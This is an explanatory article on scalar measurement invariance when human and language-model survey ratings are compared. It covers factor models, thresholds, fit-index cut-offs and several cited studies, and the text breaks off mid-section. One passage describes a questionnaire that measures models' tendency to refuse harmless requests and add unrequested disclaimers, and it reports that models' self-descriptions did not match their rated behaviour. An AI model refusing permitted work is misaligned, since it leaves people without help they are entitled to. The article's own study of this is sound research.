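# Scalar non-invariance in language model survey responses: when human and model mean ratings cannot be compared

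## How rating scales measure a trait, and how a language model becomes a survey sample

Psychologists and survey researchers measure attitudes, moods and personality with rating scales, which are questions that a person answers by choosing one of several ordered categories, commonly from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". A questionnaire usually has several such questions, or items, about the same thing, and a person's score is the sum or average of the answers. Researchers have recently given the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some want to describe the models, others want to use them in place of human respondents, and both groups compare average ratings.

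Suppose a language model averages 3.5 on a five-point item, people average 3.0, and the researchers report that the model has more of the trait. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a simplified study of this kind, in which someone gives a language model a Big Five test, the standard questionnaire for five broad dimensions of personality, and compares its average score with the human average. They say that a substantial body of work resembles this study. The comparison assumes that a person and a language model with the same amount of the trait would give the same rating on average. Specialists in psychological measurement call this assumption scalar invariance, and its failure scalar non-invariance. If the model ticks 4 where a person with the same amount of the trait ticks 3, some or all of the half-point difference reflects how each uses the scale.

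### The trait and its items

A trait, written η, is the unobserved quantity that a questionnaire is meant to measure. The linear factor model ties it to the answer x on one item:

x = ν + λη + ε

*Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) uses the item "crying makes me feel better", from a questionnaire on beliefs about crying. A person's answer is the sum of three parts. The first is the intercept (ν), the answer expected from somebody at zero on the trait, which here is a belief about crying. The second is the person's level of the trait multiplied by the loading (λ), which is how strongly answers to this item follow the trait. The third is a remainder (ε) for everything else, such as a recent funeral or a slip of the pen. The trait has no natural zero, so researchers choose one, often by setting one group's average to zero. With an intercept of 3.0 and a loading of 0.8,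 somebody one unit above that average is expected to answer 3.8. In a group with the same loading but an intercept of 3.5, the expected answer is half a point higher at every level of the trait.

Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations among items, because two items with high loadings on the same trait correlate strongly. It estimates the intercepts from the average answer to each item.

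Many questionnaires also contain reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates less of the trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give an example from a neuroticism scale, where "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Before averaging, researchers flip the reverse-keyed answers, so on a five-point scale x becomes 6 − x and a 1 becomes a 5. *semanticfa* (2026) does this for 18 of the 50 items in a personality questionnaire. Reverse-keyed items are meant to distinguish the trait from a habit of agreeing. A worrier agrees with the first statement and disagrees with the second, while someone who agrees with everything agrees with both. A habit of answering in a certain way regardless of what the item says is called a response style.

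Flipping answers can also hide a habit of agreeing. On a five-point scale, a respondent who ticks 4 throughout scores 4 on the forward-keyed items and 2 on the flipped ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is 3.0, the midpoint. Sühr and colleagues point out that this looks human, because human averages on the Big Five ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 in one reference sample. To detect the habit, researchers therefore need the answers as they were before flipping.

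### From a continuum to five boxes

The linear equation treats answers as points on a continuous line, although a respondent can only tick 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The ordinal version of the factor model keeps the right-hand side and puts something else on the left:

y* = ν + λη + ε

Here y* is an underlying response that can take any value and that nobody observes. Thresholds, written τ, cut its continuum into categories. Five categories need four thresholds: the respondent ticks 1 if y* falls below the first, 2 if it falls between the first and the second, and so on up to 5 above the fourth. If ε follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability of a given category is the area between its lower threshold τₗ and its upper threshold τᵤ:

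P(category | η) = Φ[(τᵤ − ν − λη)/σ] − Φ[(τₗ − ν − λη)/σ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The lowest category has no lower limit and the highest no upper one.)

Suppose the thresholds are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, σ is 1, and ν + λη is 3 for a group of respondents. They tick 3 with probability .38, 4 with probability .24 and 5 with probability .07. They are as likely to tick 2 as 4, and 1 as 5, so their average answer is 3.0. Lowering all four thresholds by half a unit, with the trait unchanged, raises the average to about 3.5, which reproduces the gap in the opening example. Tse and colleagues make the same point with a single answer on an item scored 0, 1 or 2. An underlying response of 1.25 falls in category 1 for a group whose second threshold is 1.5, but in category 2 for a group whose second threshold is 1.0.

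Thresholds and intercepts are partly interchangeable, which causes some confusion in the literature. Only the difference τ − ν enters the formula, so adding the same constant to an item's intercept and to all its thresholds has no observable effect. *Identification of Confirmatory Factor Analysis Models of Different Levels of Invariance* (Wu and Estabrook, 2016) analyses the full set of transformations with this property. Because the data cannot determine both quantities, common software sets the intercepts to zero and estimates the thresholds. An intercept half a unit higher in one group then appears as four thresholds half a unit lower. Thresholds can also shift separately, which a change in the intercept cannot reproduce. For example, a respondent who avoids the end categories has a low first threshold and a high fourth one, while the middle two are about the same as other people's.

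Averaging the ticked numbers corresponds to a very restricted version of this factor model. *Identification and Scaling of Latent Variables in Ordinal Factor Analysis* (Merkle, Winter and Fitzsimmons, 2025) set every loading to 1 and spaced the thresholds evenly at 1.5, 2.5 and so on, then computed trait estimates for every possible pattern of answers to two to ten five-point items. The estimates were all close to the plain average, although answers of 1 or 5 pulled them somewhat away from it. So a researcher who averages raw answers treats the items as interchangeable and the categories as equally wide. When the averages come from people and from a language model, the researcher also treats the category widths as the same for both.

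### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Measurement invariance, in its full sense, means that the probability of each answer depends on the respondent's level of the trait and not on their group. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, stress that the groups' scores may still differ, and that invariance only makes comparing them meaningful. Researchers can't check this definition directly because they can't observe the trait. Instead, they test which parameters of the factor model two groups share, and they distinguish levels of invariance, each of which includes the requirements of the one before.

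Configural invariance requires that the same items belong to the same factors in both groups, where a factor represents a trait in the statistical model. For example, "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" would need to belong to the same factor in both people's answers and the language model's. Configural invariance alone does not justify any numerical comparison between the groups.

Metric invariance also requires equal loadings across groups. A one-unit difference in the trait then goes with the same difference in answers in both groups, so researchers can compare how the trait is associated with other variables. Leitgöb and colleagues give the example of attitudes to immigration in Germany and the United States. With equal loadings, researchers can determine whether attitudes change more steeply with age in one country than in the other, but not which country is more welcoming, because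 the lines relating attitudes to answers can have the same slope but start at different heights.

Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts or, for ordinal items, equal thresholds. Respondents at the same level of the trait then have the same expected response to each item, so researchers can compare the trait's average level across groups. Many methodologists accept partial scalar invariance, in which at least two items per factor have equal loadings and intercepts, provided the analysis allows for differences in the other items.

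A further level, residual or strict invariance, also requires the remainder ε to have the same variance in both groups. Tse and colleagues show that for rating items with three or more categories, scalar invariance is enough to compare the trait means that a factor model estimates, but comparing raw averages also requires residual invariance.

### How researchers test for it

The usual tool is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher specifies which items belong to which factor, fits that model to both groups at once, and then constrains more and more parameters to be equal across the groups. The configural model leaves loadings and intercepts free to differ, the metric model equates the loadings, and the scalar model equates the intercepts too. For ordinal items, researchers usually equate thresholds in the last step, as Baghaei, Strietholt and Christiansen (2026) do in *A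 large-scale empirical investigation of measurement invariance decisions*, with student and teacher questionnaires from 32 educational systems. If the groups share the parameters, these constraints should worsen the fit only slightly.

The first step is to check that the factor model fits acceptably within each group. Equality across groups is worth testing only if it does, since each added constraint can only make a poor fit worse, as *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) explains.

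Researchers judge fit mainly by two indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how far the factor model improves on a baseline in which the items are uncorrelated, and it equals 1 for perfect fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the complexity of the factor model, so lower is better. Baghaei and colleagues required a CFI above .95 and an RMSEA below .10 at the configural step. Researchers judge each later step by the change in these indices from the step before, ΔCFI and ΔRMSEA. Some use a significance test on the difference in fit, but in large samples it detects differences too small to matter.

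*Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) applies a common rule from the methodologist Fang Fang Chen. In its version for samples above 300, a fall in CFI of .010 or more, together with a rise in RMSEA of .015 or more, indicates non-invariance. The cut-offs remain in dispute. Sterner (2025), in *On the Investigation of Measurement Invariance*, gives .01 for both and warns against taking any fixed cut-off at face value.

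Two human surveys illustrate these tests. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) tests a new questionnaire across gender, first-generation status and field of study. CFI never changed by more than .002 and RMSEA never rose, so the researchers could compare group means. In the international data, one of the student scales passed the metric step, where its CFI rose by .007, but its CFI then fell by .026 at the scalar step. The items related to the trait in much the same way across countries, but students with the same level of the trait did not choose the same response categories.

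With ordinal items, researchers must first fix the scale of y*. Wu and Estabrook showed that a choice of scale that is harmless in the configural model can become a real restriction once other parameters have to be equal, so that different choices lead to different verdicts. Some researchers therefore change the order and equate the thresholds first, then the loadings, then the intercepts of y*. *Psychometric properties of the symptom and nutrition assessment questionnaire* uses this order, and applies the usual cut-offs with caution because they were developed for continuous items. Two papers that both report "scalar invariance" may thus have equated different parameters in a different order.

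### What counts as a respondent

Factor analysis relies on differences between respondents. A single completed questionnaire contains no correlations across respondents, so a researcher testing invariance between people and a language model needs many sets of model answers too. The 3.5 in the opening example could be an average over personas, language models or repeated runs. All three are called an LLM sample, but a loading means something different in each.

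Researchers can use personas to have one language model answer as many people. They write a description of each person, such as a 54-year-old nurse in Ohio who goes to church every week, and tell the model to fill in the questionnaire as that person would. Each set of answers is a simulated respondent. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) uses simulated data in place of a population sample and tests invariance between the simulated men and women, and *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares simulated respondents from a range of language models with a human sample. Simulated respondents from the same language model differ mainly in their descriptions, so a loading reflects how closely the answers to an item follow what the descriptions imply about the trait. If the model has a fixed tendency in how it uses the scale, every simulated respondent may share it.

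Other researchers treat each language model as one respondent. Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 language models, 46 open-source and 10 proprietary, and compared them with 20,993 people. They presented each item in a fresh context, so the models could not see their earlier answers, whereas people can remember theirs. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses a sample of 25. Differences between respondents in these samples come from the models' size, training data and developers' later tuning. The average describes the particular products that the researchers include, and it changes if they include different ones. These samples are also small for the standard test, whose rule of thumb assumes more than 300 respondents, and two releases from one company are less independent than two strangers in a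 survey.

The simplest way to build a sample is to give one language model the same questionnaire a hundred times, with no persona. A language model normally draws each word at random from a set of probabilities, so its answers can differ from run to run. The researcher may add variety by shuffling the items or rewording the instructions. With the randomness switched off and the wording fixed, the runs should be identical, leaving no variation to analyse. Even when the answers vary, it is unclear what the factor could represent. Sühr and colleagues write the loading as the covariance of answer and trait divided by the variance of the trait. If the trait is a stable property of the language model, it has no variance across runs, and the loading is undefined. Any correlations among the items then come from the random draws or the changes in wording. More runs will give a more precise estimate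 of the language model's mean rating, but they cannot show whether its intercepts match those of people.

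## Why a shared factor structure does not make means comparable

A language model's answers may pass the first two steps of an invariance test, with the items belonging to the same factors as in people's answers and the loadings equal. The questionnaire may also be as reliable as it is in a human sample. Methodologists who take a strict position on invariance hold that this evidence does not justify comparing averages, because none of it concerns averages. Wu, Li and Zumbo, in an article on comparisons between countries, warn that comparability "should never be naively assumed" without evidence, and they extend this advice to any groups of respondents. Sterner calls invariance a prerequisite for meaningful comparisons between groups. The argument for the strict position is mostly algebra, so it holds for language models whatever one believes about their psychology.

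### The two parts of a gap between means

In the linear factor model, a respondent's answer to an item is ν + λη + ε. The remainder ε averages out to zero across a group, so the group's average answer is ν + λη, where η now stands for the group's average level of the trait. Subtracting the human average from the language model's, with the same loading in both groups, gives

mean_model − mean_human = (ν_model − ν_human) + λ(η_model − η_human)

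The first bracket is bias, the difference between the answers that a model and a person would give if they had the same amount of the trait. The second bracket is the trait difference, which is what the researcher wants to know. The researcher observes only the sum. If the observed gap is 0.5 and the loading is 0.8, equal intercepts imply that the model is 0.625 units higher on the trait. If the model's intercept is 0.5 higher, there is no trait difference. If the intercept is 0.8 higher, the model is 0.375 units lower on the trait than people are, despite its higher average rating.

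Collecting more answers does not separate a difference in the trait from a difference in intercepts. Adding items helps only when their intercept differences run in opposite directions and partly cancel, because the bias in a questionnaire average is the average of those differences. If the model tends to answer higher on every item, a questionnaire of 300 items is as biased as one of ten.

Meredith (1993) first defined the condition that removes the bias, in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*. He called it strong factorial invariance, which corresponds to what most researchers now call scalar invariance. It has two equations, one for the covariances among the items and one for their means. The second requires that groups differ in their average answers only because they differ in their average level of the trait. Meredith stressed that researchers therefore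 have to model the means, which many factor analyses leave out, as well as the covariances.

### What the correlations leave out

A covariance measures whether respondents who are above average on one item also tend to be above average on another. If everyone's answer to an item rises by the same constant c, the item's average rises by c too, and everyone's distance from the average stays the same:

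Cov(x₁ + c, x₂) = Cov(x₁, x₂)

Factor analysis estimates loadings from these covariances, so the loadings stay the same too. Many analyses discard the averages even earlier because they start from a table of correlations, which standardizes every item to a mean of zero.

The same holds for reliability. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the items in a questionnaire vary together. For k items it is

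α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If four items each have a loading of 0.8 and a remainder with variance 0.36, and the trait has variance 1, then each item has a variance of 1, each pair of items has a covariance of 0.64, and the total score has a variance of 11.68. This gives an alpha of .88. Adding half a point to every answer raises the average from 3.0 to 3.5 but leaves alpha unchanged, because alpha is calculated only from variances. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) gives the corresponding formulas for McDonald's omega, a reliability coefficient based on the factor model. The expected total score is the sum of the intercepts plus the trait mean times the sum of the loadings, whereas omega depends on the loadings, the trait variance and the remainder variances, but not on the intercepts.

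Configural and metric invariance tests cannot detect group differences in item averages. In both steps, each group has its own intercepts, so the factor model can reproduce every item's average exactly. Human and model averages could differ by two points on one item of a ten-item questionnaire and match on the other nine without affecting the fit indices. The scalar step is the first in which the averages can worsen the fit.

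Real rating scales have a maximum and a fixed set of values, so a change in thresholds does not simply add a constant to every rating. It can also alter the spread of the ratings and, to some extent, their correlations. Researchers who use the ordinal factor model avoid this by estimating the correlations among the underlying responses y*, which do not depend on where the thresholds are. The loadings from this model, which suits rating scales better, therefore reveal less about threshold differences than loadings estimated from the ratings themselves.

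Equal loadings with unequal intercepts also occur in real human data. Meredith analysed 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men, all around 53 years old. The same loadings worked for both sexes. When he let the sexes differ in their average scores on particular tests beyond any difference in the underlying abilities, the factor model fitted well, even with equal residual variances (p = .18). When he required all differences to come through the underlying abilities, it no longer fitted well (p = .002). He thought the sex difference specific to the general knowledge test was almost surely due to the men's being more highly educated. If so, treating the difference on that test as a difference in ability would partly confuse schooling with ability.

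Meredith defined invariance relative to a particular way of dividing respondents into groups, and noted that a test can be invariant for one division and not for another. Evidence that a personality questionnaire has equal intercepts for men and women, or for Germans and Americans, therefore does not show that it has equal intercepts for people and language models. Even a long record of studies with people provides little evidence of this, because none of those studies included language models.

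### A spurious gap from different thresholds

The same problem is easier to see with thresholds. Suppose the trait follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 both among people and among a language model's simulated respondents, so the two groups do not differ on the trait. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the underlying response to a five-point item exactly equals the trait.

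People move from one category to the next at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The simulated respondents do so at −2.5, −1.5, 0 and 2, which means that they leave the two "disagree" categories early and need a very high level of the trait before they tick 5. These thresholds are invented, and whether real language models have similar ones is an empirical question. The table shows what share of each group ends up in each category:

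| Group | Trait mean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean rating | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 6.7% | 24.2% | 38.3% | 24.2% | 6.7% | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| Model | 0 | 0.6% | 6.1% | 43.3% | 47.7% | 2.3% | 3.45 | 0.67 |
| Model | −0.7 | 3.6% | 17.6% | 54.6% | 23.8% | 0.3% | 3.00 | 0.76 |

The first two rows differ by 0.45 points, or about half a standard deviation, although the groups have the same trait distribution. With 500 respondents in each group, a t-test would give a t of about 8, and the researcher would report a highly significant difference in the trait.

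The average rating is 1 plus the share of respondents above the first threshold, plus the share above the second, and so on, so the 0.45 gap can be split by threshold. The model's lower first, second and third thresholds add 0.06, 0.24 and 0.19 to its average, and its higher fourth threshold subtracts 0.04. Most of the gap comes from the two middle thresholds, where most respondents are. Even a large difference in the first or last threshold can matter little if few respondents are near it.

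The simulated respondents vary as much on the trait as people do, but their ratings have a smaller standard deviation (0.67 against 1.01) because the thresholds put 91% of them in categories 3 and 4. This difference could also lead a researcher to conclude, wrongly, that the simulated respondents are more alike than people are.

In this example a scalar test could detect the problem, given enough respondents. Adjacent human thresholds are all one unit apart, while the model's are 1, 1.5 and 2 units apart. A change in the mean and spread of a normally distributed trait can't turn equal distances into unequal ones. But a researcher who looked only at the loadings and alpha would see no reason to run the test.

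### How a real difference can disappear

The last row of the table shows the opposite error. The model's thresholds are the same as before, but the average trait level of its simulated respondents is 0.7 standard deviations below that of people, a large difference by the standards of psychology. The lower trait level lowers the average rating by 0.45 and the thresholds raise it by 0.45, so the model's average rating is 3.00, the same as people's.

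So a finding of no difference relies on scalar invariance as much as a finding of a difference does. This matters most to researchers who want simulated respondents to stand in for people, since they naturally take matching averages as a sign of success. In the example, the averages match only because two errors happen to cancel, and they would no longer match on a topic where the simulated respondents had a different trait level. Comparing the full distributions as well as the averages would give the researcher some warning, because 6.7% of people tick 5 but only 0.3% of the simulated respondents do.

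A real difference can also go undetected when the thresholds are equal, if the remainder ε varies more in one group than in the other. Tse and colleagues simulated 1,000 respondents answering seven five-point items, with a trait difference of 0.2 between the groups. Loadings and thresholds were equal, but the remainder had different variances on three of the items. A t-test on the average ratings found no significant difference (p = .22). The factor model, which allows for these unequal variances, estimated the difference at 0.15, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.30. This was one simulated data set, so chance may have contributed to the contrast, but the mechanism is general. When a group's average is away from the middle of the thresholds, extra noise moves more respondents across the thresholds on one side than on the other, so the average rating shifts even though the trait does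 not.

### A bias that passes the test

The strict position, as described so far, requires researchers to test for scalar invariance before they compare means. The test also has a limit, which makes the position stricter.

Lowering all four human thresholds by half a unit raises the average rating from 3.00 to 3.48. Raising the trait mean to 0.5 instead has the same effect. The share of respondents in each category is also the same in both cases, because a respondent's category depends only on the distance between the underlying response and the thresholds.

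The same is true of a whole questionnaire. Raising the trait by δ raises the underlying response to an item by λδ, so lowering all of that item's thresholds by λδ has the same effect. If the thresholds of every item shift in this way, the probability of every pattern of answers is the same as if the trait had changed. When the loadings are equal, the shift is the same size for every item. No statistical test can distinguish a change in the trait from this shift in thresholds, however many respondents there are, because both predict the same data. The shift is one of the unobservable transformations that Wu and Estabrook analyse.

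To resolve the ambiguity, the software sets the human trait mean to zero, assumes equal thresholds across groups and estimates the language model's trait mean from the remaining gap. If the language model's thresholds are in fact all shifted by half a unit, the scalar test still passes and the software reports the shift as a trait difference.

In the linear model, the test checks whether the gaps between average human and model answers are proportional to the items' loadings. Suppose three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. A trait difference of 0.5 produces gaps of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, which pass. Gaps of 0.90, −0.10 and 0.10 fail because no single trait difference could produce them. Biases proportional to the loadings also pass, so the test can't detect them. With a single item there is no proportion to check, so the linear model's intercept can't be tested.

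Reverse-keyed items can expose a habit of agreeing, but a habit of giving the more flattering answer is harder to detect. A respondent with that habit disagrees with "I worry about things" and agrees with "I keep my cool", as a calmer respondent would. If the habit affects items strongly related to neuroticism more than weakly related ones, the researcher cannot distinguish it from a lower level of neuroticism using the questionnaire data alone.

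Researchers who rely on partial invariance can also misidentify which items are biased. Suppose a language model and people have the same trait level, and a questionnaire has five items with equal loadings. The model's thresholds are half a unit lower than people's on four items and the same on the fifth. The data would fit equally well if only the fifth item were biased and the trait levels differed by half a unit. Researchers normally free as few parameters as possible, which amounts to assuming that most items are unbiased. They would therefore choose the second explanation, exclude the only unbiased item from the comparison and rely on the four biased ones.

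A failed scalar test therefore shows that one trait difference cannot explain the gaps. If the test passes, a bias that is uniform across items could still be present, because the test only rules out uneven ones. Meredith reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He constructed a case in which strong factorial invariance holds but the test is still biased, because groups differ in how strongly the item-specific parts of their answers count. He called the various kinds of invariance useful idealisations that nobody can finally establish in practice. The same limits apply to comparisons between human groups, but researchers often know something about how those groups understand and use the scale, and can judge whether a uniform shift is likely. They have much less evidence for judging this in a language model.

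Even if a researcher assumes scalar invariance, it justifies comparing only groups, not individuals. Sočan shows that inferring equal trait levels from a simulated respondent's and a person's equal total scores also requires the two groups to have equal trait means and equal omegas. Because a total score includes random error, the best estimate of a respondent's trait level lies between that score and the average of the respondent's own group. If omega is .88 in both groups and the simulated respondents average one unit higher on the trait, a simulated respondent and a person with the same total score differ in expected trait level by 1 × (1 − .88), or 0.12 units. This difference is small for a reliable questionnaire and grows as reliability falls.

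### When rescaling the categories changes the sign

Averaging the numbers 1 to 5 also assumes that the categories are equally wide, which the answers do not guarantee. Scoring the categories 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 would preserve their order, but in the threshold example, people would then average 4.00 and the simulated respondents 3.79. Because people choose the top category more often, the new scores reverse the original result, in which the simulated respondents had the higher average.

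*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) reviews a long-running dispute about this among economists who study happiness. In 2019, Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed that some rescaling can reverse virtually any finding based on rating scales. Later work identified when a reversal is possible, which is easy to check for two groups. If one group has the larger share of respondents above every boundary between categories, no order-preserving rescaling can reverse the gap. In the example, the model has the larger share above the first three boundaries but the smaller share above the fourth, so a reversal is possible.

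Whether it is plausible depends on how people understand the categories. Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 adults in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to space the eleven categories along a line to match what they had meant by the numbers. The sliders started in random positions so that respondents would not simply accept equal spacing by default. They scored each person's spacing on an index from 0, when all the steps are equal, to 1, when a single step takes up the whole scale. Their preferred analysis covered the 883 respondents who passed the checks and gave an average of 0.174. About 36% said they had wanted equal steps, and almost nobody scored above 0.5. Three other methods, including one that compared people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, mostly gave averages between 0.12 and 0.17.

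People's use of the scale is thus close to linear, which weakens the more sweeping version of the objection. Kaiser and Lepinteur also reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Some rescaling could reverse the sign of about 60% of them, but the share fell to about 25% for rescalings no more uneven than people's average use of the scale. Among the estimates that the papers' conclusions relied on, those significant at the 5% level almost never reversed within that range. The sizes of estimates were much less stable than their signs. Under equally mild rescalings, the estimated effect of unemployment relative to that of income varied between −2 and −5. By the same reasoning, a claim that a language model is on the same side of the midpoint as people deserves more trust than a claim that it is twice as far from the midpoint as they are.

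In the threshold example, reversing the gap of 0.45 requires a rescaling that scores at least 0.58 on their index, which hardly any respondent's use of the scale would justify. The near-tie in the last row of the table is much easier to reverse. The model comes out 0.05 points above people if the two lower steps are 1.2 points wide and the two upper ones 0.8, and 0.05 below if the widths are swapped. Both rescalings have an index of only 0.12. For averages this close, the order depends on a choice of step widths that the data do not determine.

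A gap that remains under every plausible rescaling may still be spurious, as the gap of 0.45 is. Rescaling changes the distances between categories in the same way for both groups, but the groups in the example have different thresholds. Kaiser and Lepinteur focus on whether the steps of a scale are equal, not on whether different respondents use the scale alike. They did find that people varied in how they spaced the categories, but age, income and other characteristics explained less than 6% of the variation. Such differences largely cancel when a researcher averages over many people. They may not cancel over a thousand simulated respondents from one language model, because those respondents may all share the same spacing.

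## Whether people and simulated respondents share a trait that can be compared

In the arithmetic so far, people and language models had the same trait, η, and only the intercepts or thresholds differed. Some researchers reject this assumption because, in their view, nobody has shown that a personality or attitude questionnaire measures any trait in a language model. They consider it premature to ask whether the model's thresholds match people's. Sühr and colleagues compare giving these questionnaires to a language model to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

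Sühr and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a human test can fail on a language model. The first is a population mismatch. Psychologists chose the items and estimated the loadings using answers from a population, such as English-speaking adults, that does not include language models. The second is a construct mismatch, in which the trait itself may not apply to the model. Psychologists define personality by differences between people in how they think, feel and behave, and systems without bodies or social lives may differ from one another in quite different ways. Sühr and colleagues also adopt the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's strict definition of validity, under which a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test results. If a language model has no neuroticism, equal loadings and thresholds would not make its neuroticism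 score meaningful.

How much this objection matters depends on what the researcher is using the model for. A researcher describing GPT-4's own personality has to assume that it has one. That assumption isn't needed when personas replace survey respondents, because the trait belongs to the person described, just as a novelist can fill in a questionnaire for an anxious character without being anxious. The simulated answers do have to depend on the described person's trait in the same way that people's answers depend on their own traits, and factor analysis can provide some evidence about whether they do.

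### The first personality tests

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reports an early attempt from 2023, in which researchers gave a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model answered as 100 short personas, such as a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga every day. A multi-group test requires acceptable fit, which the researchers defined as a CFI of at least .95. With five factors and all 60 items, the best CFI was .58 for GPT-4, .36 for GPT-3.5 and .32 for Llama 2, so the researchers did not run the multi-group test or compare intercepts.

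These figures do not clearly show a difference between people and language models, because the human baseline also failed, with a CFI of .71, and came from a different Big Five questionnaire. When the researchers fitted a single factor to each trait separately, the CFI was .78 for GPT-4 and .79 for people. A gap appeared only when they split each trait into three narrower ones, for example extraversion into sociability, assertiveness and energy level. This raised the human CFI to .90 and lowered GPT-4's to .55. Adding a factor for the habit of agreeing brought the fit for people to an acceptable level or very close to it, but the estimation did not converge for the language models. These refinements improved the fit for people but not for GPT-4, which is stronger evidence of a different structure than the initial figures.

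Sühr and colleagues compare people and GPT-4 on the item "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was .60, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variance in the answers. Over 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was .25, or 6% of the variance. The researchers also had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to each in every run.

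The low loading in this example doesn't show that GPT-4 lacks open-mindedness, because the model may have a fixed amount of it. GPT-4 answered without personas, and a stable trait doesn't vary across runs of one model. Similarly, if one person took the test 100 times in a week, the small day-to-day changes would probably not reproduce the Big Five, but nobody would conclude that the person had no personality. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, but argue that the item is unusable for measuring the personality of language models whatever the explanation.

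### A questionnaire written for language models

If human traits are the problem, researchers could write a questionnaire about how language models do differ, as Sühr and colleagues recommend. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tries this with 300 items on behaviour such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. A factor analysis of the 240 ordinary rating items gave five factors, which the author named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The factors were very similar in the two halves of the runs, and Cronbach's alpha was at least .93 for each.

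None of the five factors corresponded clearly to a Big Five trait. But with only 25 models, a correlation has to be large to be statistically reliable, and the largest here was .53. The confirmatory fit was also poor, with a CFI of .646 for the more flexible of the two factor models, so this questionnaire would not have qualified for an invariance test either.

The author then checked the answers against behaviour. The models wrote 2,500 replies to everyday requests, and 151 people rated 300 of them for the same five traits. On average, the models' self-descriptions correlated only .09 with the human ratings (confidence interval −.07 to .18). Unreliable ratings don't explain this, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78. People rated guardedness most reliably, yet its correlation was −.14. Claude Opus 4.6's self-description put it far below the average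 model on guardedness, while the raters placed it slightly above average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, .40, but its confidence interval ran from −.18 to .70.

So a questionnaire, even one written for language models, can have consistent answers and replicable factors without measuring the behaviour its items describe. If models scored higher than people on guardedness, this would show a difference in how the two describe themselves, but it would be weak evidence of how cautiously they act. The models in this study answered as themselves, so the result applies less to models answering as personas.

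### Four direct tests with British samples

The 2025 paper that reported invariance tests between simulated men and women also reported the full sequence of tests between people and simulated respondents. These tests are the most direct evidence against the view that the two groups can never share a measurement model. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and methods for four studies before generating the simulated data. In each study, between 301 and 331 people in the United Kingdom and a similar number of simulated respondents answered the same questionnaire. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini produced the simulated answers from personas that specified age, gender and, in three of the studies, ethnicity.

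The first two questionnaires already existed. One asks about noticing the effects of climate change in everyday life, and the other about confidence with digital technology. The researchers developed the other two themselves. The table gives the CFI at each step:

| Questionnaire | Items | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Residual | Researchers' verdict on scalar invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
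| Noticing climate change | 15 | .894 | .853 | .762 | .000 | Failed |
| Digital confidence | 25 | .953 | .937 | .906 | .819 | Failed |
| Shame and guilt about using AI | 9 | .980 | .972 | .961 | .000 | Passed |
| Anxiety about AI | 13 | .962 | .956 | .949 | .390 | Passed |

The climate questionnaire failed at the configural step, before loadings or intercepts could be tested for equality. The four-factor structure did not fit GPT-4o-mini's answers or people's answers well. The chi-square statistic, which measures total misfit, was 659 for the two groups together and 355 for the simulated respondents alone, so people's answers contributed roughly 300.

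The digital questionnaire is the clearest case of scalar non-invariance. Its factor structure fitted both groups and its loadings were slightly unequal, but equating the intercepts then lowered the CFI by .031 and raised the RMSEA by .019. Both changes exceed the usual limits, so this is the situation that proponents of the strict position warn about.

Whether the shame questionnaire passes depends on which version of the rule is applied. The researchers said they would accept a level of invariance only if the CFI fell by no more than .010 and the RMSEA rose by no more than .015. At the scalar step the CFI fell by .011 and the RMSEA rose by .009, so the questionnaire narrowly failed their own rule, but they called the result approximate invariance and counted it as a pass. It does pass under the version of Chen's rule given earlier, which requires both limits to be exceeded before invariance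 is rejected. Only the anxiety questionnaire, whose CFI fell by .007, passes under both versions.

#### Equal scores without invariance, and the reverse

In the climate study, where invariance failed completely, people and simulated respondents did not differ significantly in their typical score on any of the four subscales (p-values from .09 to .89). But the distributions differed in shape and spread, and the answers did not fit a common factor model, so we cannot say what the similar scores measured. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that GPT-4o-mini reproduced people's awareness of climate change.

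For the shame and anxiety questionnaires, by contrast, the researchers accepted scalar invariance, yet people and simulated respondents scored significantly differently on two of the three shame subscales and four of the five anxiety subscales. For guilt about using AI, the group that tends to score higher does so in about 71% of random pairs of one person and one simulated respondent, counting ties as half.

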